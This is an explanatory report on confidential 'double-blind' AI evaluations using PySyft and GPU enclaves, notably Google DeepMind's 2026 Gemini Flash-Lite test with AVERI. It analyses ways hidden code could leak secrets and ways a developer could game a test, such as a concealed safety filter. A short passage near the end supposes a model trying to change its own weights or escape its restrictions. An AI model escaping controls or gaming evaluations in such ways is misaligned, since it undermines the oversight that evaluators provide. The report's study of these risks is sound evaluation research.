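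The most serious gap for a company was that the evaluator could see the model's architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of its components. This did not matter for GPT-2, whose design is public, but companies often keep the architecture of their newest models secret because competitors could use it to build better models at lower cost. Trask and colleagues proposed to solve this with deferred execution, in which an evaluator writes instructions for a model without having its full design, and the owner's system fills in the details when the job runs. They had not built this into the trial. Hiding parts of the code from the other side became a central problem in the Gemini evaluation of 2026.

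### What public stand-ins can prove

The trial used public assets, so a software failure would have exposed nothing confidential. It showed that PySyft could connect two organisations to a GPU enclave, require approval from both, run a job and deliver the result to the right person. It also uncovered problems that would have occurred with any assets, such as the firewall rules and the confusing reports. Trask and colleagues believed that it was the first practical test of H100 enclaves for an AI evaluation across two organisations.

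The trial produced no useful information about a model, and was not meant to. Trask and colleagues do not report GPT-2's score. Even if they had, five questions would have been too few, because a model that answers 55 per cent of such questions correctly would get all five right about one time in 20.

The trial is also weak evidence about security. Nobody had a reason to steal GPT-2 or five public questions, and the participants do not describe any attempt to break in. A leak of both would have done no harm and might have gone unnoticed. The evidence for the enclave's security comes mainly from the design of the chips and from other people's attempts to attack them.

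The stand-ins were least suited to measuring trust, the first item on the participants' own list of measures. People may say they trust a system in a rehearsal but become much more cautious when the assets are real. Anthropic's staff could approve a job involving GPT-2 without asking whether they would risk the company's most valuable asset on the same system. UK AISI's staff did not have to decide whether to send questions about dangerous biology to a computer in a commercial data centre.

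Beers and Toner nevertheless conclude that the exercise showed a government body and an AI company can negotiate and enforce joint control over evaluations of frontier models. The evidence supports this for the procedure, but the model used was GPT-2, which was five years old and far from the frontier. They also write that the basic research challenges of scaling up have "already been addressed", leaving only engineering. The participants were less confident. They warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in a large cluster could reveal proprietary information about a model, and said this still needed research.

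OpenMined gave a more modest assessment of the trial in its August 2026 announcement of the Gemini evaluation. It said the rehearsal had provided useful feedback on security and ease of use but had not reached the main goal of having two organisations protect their actual confidential assets with an enclave.

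## The evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with secret prompts, 2026

In the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind and two outside evaluators ran tests in an enclave that held real secrets from both sides. Google DeepMind supplied the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial language model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US nonprofit that promotes third-party audits of AI developers, supplied test prompts that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own prompts. The participants announced both evaluations on 27 August 2026 and called them double-blind because neither evaluator saw the weights and Google saw neither set of prompts.

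The fullest account is the technical report *Double Blind Evals*, by Trask and colleagues. Half of its 30 authors list Google, whose model the evaluators were testing, as an affiliation. Nine list OpenMined, four AVERI, two MLCommons (the industry consortium that supplied AVERI's prompts) and one the Singapore institute. Trask lists both Google and OpenMined.

### Benchmark contamination

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing models. It becomes contaminated when some of the questions get into a model's training data. The model may then do well on those questions without having the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), compares this to a student who sees the exam questions in advance and gets a meaningless perfect score.

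Many prompts in a safety benchmark ask for harmful material, and a model does well by declining or answering safely. Suppose a model responds harmfully to 10 per cent of new prompts, but to only 1 per cent of prompts it has been trained to answer safely. If its developer accidentally trained it on safe answers to 30 per cent of the benchmark, its measured failure rate is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.3 per cent. That is about a quarter lower than its failure rate on new prompts from real users.

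Trask and colleagues cite two papers on how common and serious contamination is. They say that *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models. But according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), MINT Research's digest of recent publications, that paper's abstract mentions only "substantial instances" of misuse, in tests of mathematical reasoning, so the figure of one half is Trask and colleagues' reading of the results. The other paper, by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), found that contamination inflates scores more when more of the test has leaked and when the model is larger.

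Trask and colleagues also cite *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) on a different problem: choosing the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality even if nobody has seen the questions. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote on models' answers. Trask and colleagues say Meta then published the top scorer. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score will be about 10 points too high on average.

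Secret prompts would not stop a developer from testing several variants of a model and picking the best one from the scores alone. To prevent this, an evaluator would have to limit the number of variants or withhold the scores. The double-blind procedure could help the evaluator withhold scores, since the parties agree in advance who receives the result.

The evidence about contamination is also only partly relevant to the pilot. Public benchmark questions can enter training data through the web, and an evaluator can prevent that by never publishing them. An enclave protects against the narrower risk that unpublished questions leak to the developer during the test.

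### No-logging promises and contracts

When evaluators test a proprietary model through its owner's API, the owner may promise not to store their prompts (a zero-logging policy) and sign a contract not to use them in training. Isaac and colleagues say such measures "have long kept external test prompts confidential", and the technical report contains nearly the same sentence. Google has an interest in this view, because earlier tests of its models would be in doubt if the measures had failed to keep prompts confidential.

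Trask and colleagues nevertheless argue that contracts and zero-logging systems may not be enough, because they could fail by accident. For example, an engineer investigating a fault might switch on detailed logging for an afternoon, and a team assembling training data months later might include that log. The evaluator would probably never find out, so the contract would offer little protection.

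The argument is reasonable, but Trask and colleagues cite no case in which prompts leaked despite such an agreement. The pilot was therefore a precaution against a leak that would be hard to detect. This precaution matters more when the prompts themselves may be sensitive, and Isaac and colleagues single out cybersecurity evaluations and evaluations by government bodies.

An evaluator could avoid the API by obtaining a copy of the weights. According to Trask and colleagues, many evaluators need this direct access for certain high-stakes tests, and some receive it. With the weights, they can examine or alter the model's internal activity, calculate the exact probability it gives to each word, and repeat a test offline under identical conditions. However, owners tend to give this access to people with close ties to them, such as employees. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who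 has received a leading model's weights in order to protect a benchmark.

The pilot did not attempt these deeper tests. According to the published accounts, evaluators sent prompts and collected responses, much as they could have through an API, except that Google could not read either. An enclave could support tests of the model's internal activity, because the weights are already inside it. But the results would reveal more about the model than ordinary responses do, so an owner would probably be slower to approve these tests.

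### Code that neither side may read in full

Chip makers designed enclaves to protect a customer from the company that runs the computer. A double-blind evaluation also has to protect two users of the same enclave from each other. Trask and colleagues use the millionaires' problem, a standard example in cryptography, to explain how this can work.

Two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with an open-source program that accepts a balance from each, announces who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check the enclave's signed report to confirm it is running this program, then send their balances.

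This works because each millionaire can read the whole program and only the balances are secret. In a model evaluation, some of the code may be secret too. The owner has to supply inference code (the program that runs the model), which can reveal how the model is built. The evaluator may supply code that reveals how it scores the responses. If each side hides its code, neither can tell whether the other's code will copy its secrets out of the enclave.

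Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute did not solve this problem in their 2024 rehearsal, where the evaluator could see the model's architecture. OpenMined proposed deferred execution as a remedy at the time, but Trask and colleagues still list it as future work in 2026. They now propose letting each side redact parts of its code and restricting what the redacted parts can do.

A secret program is made of smaller functions, which are made of still smaller ones, down to pieces too basic to be anyone's trade secret. For example, a language model's inference code may consist largely of calls to PyTorch or JAX, two open-source libraries for building neural networks. The owner's secret is how those calls are combined.

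The two sides can therefore agree on an allow-list of functions that redacted code may call. The list can include functions that only calculate, such as one that adds two arrays of numbers, but not functions that open a network connection or write data where another program could send it out.

The owner might show the evaluator the code that reads a prompt, passes it to a redacted block and writes the response to the agreed output. The evaluator would not see how many layers the block contains or how they connect. OpenMined's tool syft-restrict would check the block when the owner submitted it and confirm that it called only functions on the list. Because none of those functions can send data, the block could not send data either, however the owner combined them.

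The check works only if the tool finds every call. Python lets a program choose a function while it is running, so a block that looks harmless could still construct the name of a forbidden function later. The tool has to reject such tricks or stop them from working. Trask and colleagues do not explain how it does this, and they publish neither the allow-list nor any attempt to defeat it.

The allow-list also doesn't cover the agreed output. If both sides received the model's responses, hidden inference code could disguise the evaluator's prompts as part of the response text, using only permitted calculations. According to OpenMined, Google received neither the prompts nor the responses in the pilot, so the prompts could not leak this way.

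The model owner is harder to protect in the same way, because the evaluator has to receive a result. Trask and colleagues say that the evaluator's hidden code should call only functions that neither use the network nor leak the owner's intellectual property. But functions that are harmless individually can leak a secret when combined. For example, hidden scoring code could read the weights, multiply them by one and return them as the "score". The owner therefore also has to limit the size of the result. A result of 100 four-byte numbers takes up only 400 bytes, while the weights of a model with a billion parameters take up about 2 GB.

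AVERI may not have needed to hide any scoring code, because its staff graded the responses outside the enclave. Google had more to keep secret, and AVERI agreed to go ahead knowing that it could not inspect some of Google's code and that the allow-list could not cover that code either.

### The seven steps

Trask and colleagues set out the whole procedure in seven steps:

1. The model owner gathers the weights and inference code, the evaluator gathers the prompts and evaluation code, and the two confirm that they want to work together.
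2. One of them starts an enclave, for example on a commercial cloud service, and pays for it.
3. Each side uses PySyft to request a signed hash (a fingerprint) of the enclave's software and checks it.
4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, each can upload a mock version of its model or benchmark for the other to practise on. They can skip this step if the model has a standard interface.
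5. Each side uploads its private assets and its code, with redactions if it wants them.
6. Each side receives the other's redacted code, along with syft-restrict's confirmation that the hidden parts call only permitted functions, and decides whether to approve it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one or both of them, as they agreed when they submitted it.

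The side that starts the enclave can also switch it off, but has no other special power over it. A model owner that hosts the enclave could therefore stop an evaluation but not read it. Being able to stop a run would be more worrying if the owner could see results during the run, because it could then end a test that was going badly.

In the 2026 list, the secrets enter the enclave at step 5, before the approvals at step 6. In the 2024 rehearsal, the model and the questions moved in only after both sides had approved the code. Under the 2026 order, the secrets are safe before approval only if PySyft reliably refuses to run unapproved code. MINT Research, however, describes the more cautious order, with approval before the prompts and weights entered the enclave. The actual runs may have departed from the general procedure, or the digest may have simplified it.

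Staff on each side can do their part from an ordinary Python session, such as a notebook in a web browser. This setup may require fewer firewall changes than in 2024, because both sides can connect to the enclave without accepting incoming connections.

### The evaluators and their prompts

AVERI began work in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI. After the announcement, an X user asked whether Google DeepMind had paid for the audit. According to MINT Research, Brundage replied that AVERI had taken no compensation for the work. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, though it accepts free use of models from several of those companies, including Google DeepMind.

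The participants already had ties to one another. OpenMined names Brundage, and Isaac of Google DeepMind, among the people who "stewarded" PySyft over the years, and it thanks Google for early funding. Its main supporter for the enclave work was the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. This does not show that AVERI was lenient, but AVERI's willingness to use the software is weaker evidence of its appeal to evaluators in general than a newcomer's would be.

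The prompts came from AILuminate, MLCommons' benchmark for the safety of AI chat systems. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the standard version has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private test prompts in each language. AVERI instead used a selection from a reserve set, which no model had processed before. MLCommons keeps reserves so that it can replace prompts over time, according to MINT Research.

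Trask and colleagues say the selected prompts covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. They name two versions of the benchmark without explaining the difference. In the introduction, they say the prompts came from the collection for AIRR 1.0, named after MLCommons' working groups on AI risk and reliability, but in the description of the experiment, they attribute the hazards and the rules for judging a response to AIRR 1.4. AVERI may have taken older prompts and graded the responses under newer rules, or one of the numbers may be a mistake. The discrepancy matters for comparing the results with other AILuminate scores, because a change in the rules can change the failure rate even if the model stays the same.

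MLCommons relied on ordinary contracts to keep the prompts secret before they reached the enclave. Outside data providers produced the prompts under strict non-disclosure terms, which also set requirements on where the prompts came from. MLCommons did not share the prompts widely with its own working groups, which included representatives of AVERI. The enclave could protect the prompts from Google during the test, but not from a careless data provider, which might also work for AI developers. This risk is smaller than that of showing the prompts to the company under test, but Trask and colleagues' criticism of contracts also applies to it.

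Grading also differed from the standard AILuminate procedure. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes using a set of specialised AI models to identify responses that break the benchmark's rules. The tested system then receives a grade from "Poor" to "Excellent", based on its percentage of violations and generally relative to two small open-weight models that do well on the benchmark. In the pilot, AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the responses, which its own staff then graded.

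Human graders may notice problems that an automated grader would miss, but they cannot easily read 12,000 responses. Their grades are also hard to compare with the public ones, because people and software may disagree about what counts as a violation. AVERI's method suited a small trial meant mainly to test the procedure.

It also differed from the general design, in which the evaluator receives only aggregate figures. If AVERI's staff read and graded the responses, the enclave must have released them. That would have given AVERI much more detailed evidence than a single score, but also revealed more about the model's behaviour. Google probably had little reason to object, since anyone could already collect responses from Flash-Lite through its public service.

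Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its evaluation after AVERI's, using a private set of prompts designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. General benchmarks can miss such content because whether a remark about a religious or ethnic group is inflammatory may depend on local history and language. The institute used its own prompts, whereas AVERI used material that belonged to MLCommons, so the institute's evaluation is the more direct example of a government body protecting its own test from the company being tested.

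### The machine

Both evaluations used Google Cloud, but Trask and colleagues describe the set-up in detail only for the AILuminate run. That run used Confidential Space, a Google Cloud service that lets several parties use an enclave to process data they do not want to share. The virtual machine had Intel's enclave technology, TDX, and one NVIDIA H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. It ran PySyft 0.10 and Google's own software for serving Gemini.

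MLCommons's MedPerf platform tests medical AI on patient data that never leave the institution holding them. Before this evaluation, it had also tested encrypted medical imaging models inside Confidential Space.

At start-up, the enclave received the uncompressed weights over an encrypted connection. Google's model server then communicated through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine without a network. A model server that can work without a network connection has fewer ways to send prompts elsewhere.

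The table compares the AVERI evaluation with the 2024 rehearsal.

| | Anthropic and UK AISI, 2024 | Google DeepMind and AVERI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, proprietary |
| Test material | Five public biology questions | Unused AILuminate prompts, number not published |
| Cloud service | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
| Enclave technology | AMD SEV-SNP and one NVIDIA H100 | Intel TDX and one NVIDIA H100 |
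| Hidden code | Not supported | Redaction with an allow-list, applied in part |
| Time taken | 28 minutes, including approval | Not published |
| Model's score | Not published | Not published |

PySyft worked on a different cloud and a different maker's processor, which suggests that evaluators could choose another supplier if they distrusted one.

Flash-Lite was a convenient model for this hardware. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July 2025, about a year before the pilot, and Google promoted the model as the fastest and cheapest in the Gemini 2.5 family. A GPU with 80 GB of memory can hold at most 40 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 80 billion at one byte, before leaving room for calculations. If all the weights were on the GPU, competitors can therefore use the published set-up to work out an upper limit on the model's size, which companies often don't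 disclose. For larger models, Trask and colleagues plan to use clusters of GPUs with encrypted connections between them.

Trask and colleagues again put the computing overhead at less than 5 per cent, citing measurements NVIDIA published in 2023. They again report no speeds from their own run.

### The published results

Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical report for the pilot's "methodology and findings", but the report has no findings about how safely Flash-Lite behaved. Trask and colleagues give no scores or example responses for either evaluation and don't say how many prompts the evaluators used. According to MINT Research, AVERI's account, by Carly Tryens, contains no score either. AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative observations and some small-scale quantitative results.

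The participants had some good reasons to publish only the method. A small, hand-graded sample could have produced a misleading headline about the model, and detailed examples could have revealed the prompts. But Isaac and colleagues justify the method by saying that policymakers, researchers and businesses need benchmark results they can trust, and none of these groups received a result. The only outside reader of AVERI's findings that the accounts mention is Google, whose model was being tested.

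The pilot provides no evidence on whether contamination had affected Flash-Lite's earlier scores. The evaluators could have tested this by giving the model public practice prompts and secret prompts of similar difficulty. If the model had learned the public prompts, it would probably have failed less often on them than on the secret ones.

Such a comparison would not need an enormous sample. If the true failure rates were 5 per cent on public prompts and 10 per cent on secret ones, the standard error of the difference with 200 prompts of each kind would be √(0.05 × 0.95/200 + 0.10 × 0.90/200), or about 2.6 percentage points. The 5-point gap would be 1.9 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. With 1,000 prompts of each kind, the standard error would fall to about 1.2 points, and the same gap would be more than four standard errors. Graders could read 400 responses in a few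 days, but 2,000 would require substantial staff time or an automated grader that both sides trusted.

Staff time was apparently the main resource the pilot required. Trask and colleagues say that the biggest obstacle is now coordinating people, particularly on legal agreements and code review, rather than computing power. They don't say how many hours either task took. MINT Research's notes on Tryens's account date the pilot to July and August 2026, but those dates don't show how much of the time was spent negotiating or whether negotiations began earlier.

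The general point is believable even without figures, because it matches the 2024 rehearsal, in which reaching agreement took nearly all the time. It qualifies Beers and Toner's claim that keeping the data out of researchers' sight spared Dailymotion an extensive legal review. In the Gemini pilot, the evaluators never saw the weights, yet legal agreements were still among the main burdens. OpenMined thanks Google's legal, security and engineering staff for their work on the unfamiliar infrastructure. Two organisations with valuable secrets still had to agree on what each would permit before the software could enforce it.

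## What the Gemini evaluation still left to trust

The software also enforced less in practice than it was designed to. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask and colleagues acknowledge three gaps. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, outsiders could not rebuild the machine's operating system to check it, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. These gaps weakened the protection of AVERI's prompts but put Google's weights at little risk, because they required trust only in Google, which already had the weights.

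Isaac and colleagues mention none of these gaps in Google DeepMind's announcement and state flatly that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports only a weaker claim, that AVERI had good reasons to believe Google would not see the prompts.

### Code that AVERI could not inspect

The allow-list for redacted code works when that code consists of calls to public libraries such as PyTorch. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also depends on Google's own versions of some methods, and the participants decided that replacing them would take too much engineering work. So the enclave ran some Google code that AVERI could not read and the allow-list did not restrict. Trask and colleagues say that AVERI knew this and accepted the set-up. They don't say how much code was involved or what it did, so the size of the gap is hard to judge.

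In principle, such code could copy the prompts and send them to Google, and the attestation report would still look correct. A leak could also happen by accident, because commercial software often sends its developers crash reports, which can include the text the program was processing.

A cap on the amount of data leaving the machine would do little to protect the prompts, because a thousand prompts of 300 characters each take up only about 300 kB, less than many photographs. Keeping hidden code off the network altogether would protect them better. Google's model server helped by using connections that work only inside the machine. But the machine needed a network connection to receive the weights and the prompts, and Trask and colleagues don't say which outgoing connections it allowed or who checked them.

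### An operating system that outsiders could not rebuild

The design also requires reproducible builds, which anyone can recreate from public source code. Without them, Trask and colleagues write, a user can see that the enclave is running some fixed software, "but not which software".

Google publishes the source code for Confidential Space's operating system and the hashes that finished builds should have. But each build also uses private signing keys, so outsiders who compile the same source code get a different file. Comparing the machine's hash with the published one would expose any change after publication, but it would not show that Google had made the published build from the published source. If Google, or an intruder in its build system, had added a function during the build, the altered system would still have passed this check.

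This risk is probably smaller than the one from the hidden inference code. Trask and colleagues say outsiders have validated Google's build process, but they don't name those outsiders. If Confidential Space's other customers use the same builds, Google could have altered AVERI's only by giving every customer the altered version or by publishing a separate hash for AVERI's machine, and someone might have noticed either.

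Trask and colleagues make a similar argument about the closed-source firmware in the processor, which outsiders cannot rebuild on any cloud. Every user of the chip gets the same firmware, so a cloud operator cannot use it to target one customer. Users can also reject a machine whose firmware is older than a version they choose.

### Google's signature on its own machine

Under the design, each participant checks the attestation report independently, but in the pilot the participants relied on Google's services to sign and verify it. If those services had been faulty or dishonestly run, AVERI could have seen a valid result for a machine running altered software. This weakens the other checks too, because AVERI relied on the report to know what the machine was running.

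NVIDIA's attestation software also ran on the machine and may have provided separate evidence about the graphics processor. Trask and colleagues do not say whether AVERI itself checked that evidence.

### Google's overlapping roles

AVERI had to trust that the cloud operator and the chip maker would not collude to break the enclave's protection. An ordinary customer can easily believe this, but it was harder for AVERI because it was using the enclave to hide its prompts from Google, which ran the cloud.

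| Role in the AVERI evaluation | Who held it |
|---|---|
| Owner of the model | Google DeepMind |
| Supplier of the code that ran the model | Google |
| Operator of the cloud | Google Cloud |
| Supplier of the enclave's operating system | Google |
| Signer and verifier of the attestation report | Google |
| Maker of the main processor | Intel |
| Maker of the graphics processor | NVIDIA |
| Developer of the approval software | OpenMined |
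| Supplier of the prompts | MLCommons |
| Evaluator and grader | AVERI |

If the pilot had fully followed the design, Google would have needed a chip maker's help to read the prompts. But Google supplied both the unread code and the service that verified the machine, so it probably could have read them alone, though there is no evidence that it tried.

AVERI still had much better protection than an API would have offered. Its own staff encrypted the prompts, and Intel's hardware encrypted the machine's memory, so a curious technician at Google Cloud could not simply read the prompts. Someone at Google could have exposed them only by writing code for the purpose or making a fairly specific mistake. A deliberate theft would also have risked a scandal for the sake of prompts that MLCommons can replace. The set-up therefore protected fairly well against the accidental leaks that worry the participants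 most, but poorly against a model owner determined to cheat.

Researchers have also published physical attacks on this kind of enclave. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a specialists' meeting by its co-host FAR.AI, describes the usual protection against sophisticated physical attacks as limited and recommends enclosures that prevent tampering or at least record it. Such enclosures would matter most where the model owner has physical control of the machine, as Google did.

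Trask, who has led OpenMined, is listed in the technical report under both Google and OpenMined, so the two organisations were less separate than the table suggests. This matters because OpenMined, whose tool examined the redacted code, was the obvious candidate for an independent check on Google. The overlap does not mean that OpenMined was lenient, and other people can inspect PySyft because its code is public. None of the participants' main accounts describes an independent security review of the whole set-up. The participants deserve credit for disclosing the gaps, since outside commentators such as MINT Research learned of them from the technical report.

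A model owner and an evaluator could instead use a machine run by a third company. Tinfoil (2026), which sells enclave hosting, describes such a design by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, in which the auditor and the AI company both use Tinfoil's platform. Tinfoil is promoting its own product, and an AI company might hesitate to send its best model to another firm's platform. Evaluators could make a simpler improvement by continuing to use Google Cloud but checking the chip makers' signatures themselves.

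The participants present the pilot as a first step. Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that the organisation's pilots would aim to go "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100", which fits AVERI's decision to accept an imperfect set-up. Trask and colleagues say future work will return to the security gaps and the proprietary inference code, but give no dates. OpenMined still lists verifying what runs inside the enclave among the main challenges in its description of a later talk about the pilot. Pour Demain's Alejandro Tlaie Boria, who worked on the design that Tinfoil describes, has led OpenMined's work on AI audits since September 2026, so OpenMined may well consider a third-party host.

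### Which model AVERI tested

Even with all three gaps closed, AVERI could not have been sure that it was testing the model the public uses. Google has released several versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Trask and colleagues don't say which one they used. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* covers a preview from June 2025, and its *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Sep 2025)* covers another version from September. Google declared the model stable in July 2025.

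They also don't mention a hash that AVERI could have used to check the weights. The attestation they describe covers the software, from firmware to application, but the weights arrived after the machine had started. Even the right weights could behave differently from the public service. Google could run them with different instructions, allow more or less reasoning before each answer, or add a filter that blocks harmful responses. Someone could hide such a filter in code that the evaluator cannot read, and the evaluator would then grade a safer system than the one the public uses.

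Evaluators could partly check for this by sending, for example, 200 public practice prompts to both the enclave and the public service and comparing the responses. If the two systems behaved differently on 2 per cent of such prompts, the sample would have a 98 per cent chance of including at least one such prompt. It would be hard to recognise, though, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, this can happen even without deliberate randomness, because adding the same numbers in a different order on a graphics processor can change the result.

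FAR.AI's summary describes a stronger method, proving which version of a model is running, as feasible with current techniques. It also says that Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that ties a model's outputs to a specific set of weights. One approach is to rerun the same inputs and look for discrepancies, and a Harvard researcher presented a prototype that can handle unpredictable variation between runs.

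Another approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. Such a proof would reduce the need to trust the chip makers. Generating one has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the model, though the gap is closing. A model owner who generated the proof in the ordinary way would also have to see the prompts, so the proof would solve the identity problem but would not keep the test secret.

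### What the prompts could measure

Keeping prompts secret makes a benchmark harder to cheat on without making it a better measure of safety. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) recommends asking what someone is claiming, what the test measured, and whether the two match. It shows how people use even a respected science benchmark, GPQA, to support inflated claims about reasoning. By this standard, the pilot supports the claim that two organisations can run a test without exchanging their secrets, but it doesn't support any claim about how safe Gemini is.

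MLCommons warns that a good result on its benchmark means only that the test found no critical weakness, not that the model is safe. Experts wrote the prompts to be clear-cut and easy to assess, so the prompts differ from what real users type. Results also vary with the choice of prompts and with errors by the automatic graders. AVERI avoided the automatic graders' errors by having its staff grade the responses, but the other limits remained.

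Sample size also limits the conclusions. If an evaluator tries 300 prompts and sees no harmful responses, the true failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a service that answered a million such prompts would give about 10,000 harmful responses.

Secrecy makes some mistakes harder to find. If the model owner sees neither the prompts nor the responses, it cannot point out an ambiguous prompt or an unfair grade. Other researchers cannot check whether the prompts represent the hazard they are meant to test. A benchmark's owner could reduce this problem by publishing prompts after retiring them, or by asking a second group to grade the same responses in confidence.

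The pilot also covered only a small part of what AVERI means by an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the framework that Brundage and 47 co-authors published at AVERI's launch, defines an audit as using deep access to non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss risks that arise earlier, such as when a company uses an unreleased model internally. They also miss weaknesses in the company's procedures, such as monitoring that covers only some uses of a model. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. It hopes to do such work itself, but its argument is persuasive because a sealed test of a year-old public model could not have revealed these problems.

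Embedding evaluators in a company would not by itself make their findings public. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for embedded evaluators to be transparent about their methods, findings and terms of access. The letter came out three weeks after the Gemini announcement and concerns a different kind of evaluation, but by its standard the pilot did well on methods and badly on findings, because AVERI gave them to Google in confidence.

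### Larger models

Flash-Lite was small enough to run on one graphics processor, whereas the weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes current enclave systems as generally impractical for models of that size. Such a model would need dozens of processors like the one in the pilot, spread over several machines, and the participants would have to verify all of them. One compromised machine could expose the prompts if it handled their text.

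Trask and colleagues call this the next milestone and plan to combine it with deferred execution, which would hide more of a model's design from the evaluator. That would suit model owners, but it could also widen the gap that AVERI accepted, because an evaluator would have even less code to inspect.

Future evaluations will also involve more valuable secrets, from both developers and evaluators. Trask and colleagues call Flash-Lite "frontier-class", which is generous for a model that Google had promoted a year earlier as the cheapest in its family. Google's willingness to put it in an enclave is weak evidence that Google would do the same with its most capable unreleased model. A government would lose much more from a leak of classified questions about weapons than MLCommons would from a leak of some reserve prompts, and the government would have less reason to accept Google's word about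 the machine.

Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help with tests of highly advanced models. They suggest that if a model tried to change its own weights or escape its restrictions, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. The measurements they describe would not detect this, because the enclave takes them as the software loads. To catch a later change, the system would have to keep measuring itself throughout the test.

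### The term "double-blind"

The participants' name for the method, "double-blind", is open to dispute because the term already has a different meaning in medicine. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the researchers who assess them know who received the drug and who received a placebo, which stops their expectations from influencing the results.

The Gemini evaluation had no such safeguard. AVERI's graders knew that the responses came from Gemini, so their opinion of Google, good or bad, could have affected their judgement in borderline cases. Google also knew that its model was being tested and who was running the test. The participants use "blind" only to mean that neither side could see the other's secret. That use is natural enough, but a reader who knows the word from medicine could easily conclude that the method controls for bias. "Mutual secrecy", a term Trask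 and colleagues also use, describes the aim more accurately.

An evaluation could be blind in both senses. The evaluator could run the same prompts on several models and have its staff grade the mixed responses without knowing which model wrote each one.

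## Uptake by platforms, laboratories and governments to December 2026

Reddit is the only organisation that has clearly gone beyond a trial of PySyft, and OpenMined still describes Reddit's programme as a beta in its progress report. By December 2026 the other platforms, AI companies and government bodies had signed an agreement or completed one or two runs. The table gives the furthest step that published accounts support for each organisation.

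| Organisation | Furthest documented step | Confidential assets |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Beta programme with dozens of researchers, from 2024 | Reddit content, much of it already public |
| LinkedIn and Dailymotion | One round of audits, 2023 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, with AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Two evaluations of one model, 2026 | Yes |
| Anthropic and UK AISI | One rehearsal, 2024 | No |
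| US, Canadian and Italian statistical offices | Two test runs, 2024 | No |
| CAISI | Research agreement, 2026 | No evaluation reported |

Lists of PySyft's users often don't show these differences. OpenMined's August 2026 announcement groups Meta, Reddit, Anthropic, Google and others under "real-world pilots and partnerships". The Digital Public Goods Alliance's register entry, *PySyft*, relies on information from OpenMined and names UK AISI and the statistical offices of Brazil and Uruguay among the users. UK AISI's only documented use involved a public model and five public questions, so being listed doesn't imply regular use.

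### Reddit and the Christchurch Call platforms

Reddit wanted to keep its content available for non-commercial academic research while protecting its users. The nonprofit OpenMined agreed to design the privacy technology and create secure environments for the researchers' computations, according to its post *Announcing our Partnership with Reddit to Expand Privacy-Preserving Researcher Access*. OpenMined's later post, *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!*, reports that dozens of researchers had joined the program. Their subjects included political conversation across party lines, the sharing of health information, recruitment for clinical trials and the detection of AI-generated text.

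The Reddit programme is the best evidence that PySyft can support many researchers at once. It is not an audit like the 2023 pilots, however, because its listed subjects concern what people write on Reddit rather than how Reddit's algorithms rank it. Most Reddit posts are already public, so the company also gives up less than LinkedIn did when it opened its feed logs. OpenMined gives no exact number of researchers or completed studies, and it quotes only two participants, both enthusiastic. Neither post explains whether Reddit's staff review each piece of code before it runs.

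For Reddit's programme, OpenMined was working to set up an external board, drawn from the research community, that would approve or reject requests for data. In every earlier PySyft deployment, the owner had made those decisions. When it described the plan, OpenMined was still asking researchers how open the review process should be and how to keep the board's members active.

The Christchurch Call initiative does not seem to have reached a second phase. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025), a project summary for that year's AI Action Summit, says only that participants "would like to" turn the pilot into a global research network. LinkedIn and Dailymotion probably did not keep the system open to outside researchers. OpenMined's product page for the software, *PySyft*, describes the work with Dailymotion and Microsoft, LinkedIn's owner, in the past tense,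 but calls OpenMined's projects with statistical offices "active".

Large platforms have built their own research environments, so they have little reason to pay for another. According to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), most of those covered by EU law offer researchers an API or a virtual data enclave, a controlled environment similar to Meta's clean room. The enclaves most like PySyft let researchers submit code and receive output that the platform has checked. But each platform writes its own rules and decides which formats, account types and historical records to include. PySyft would give researchers one workflow for every platform and source code they could inspect, though each platform would still choose which data to load.

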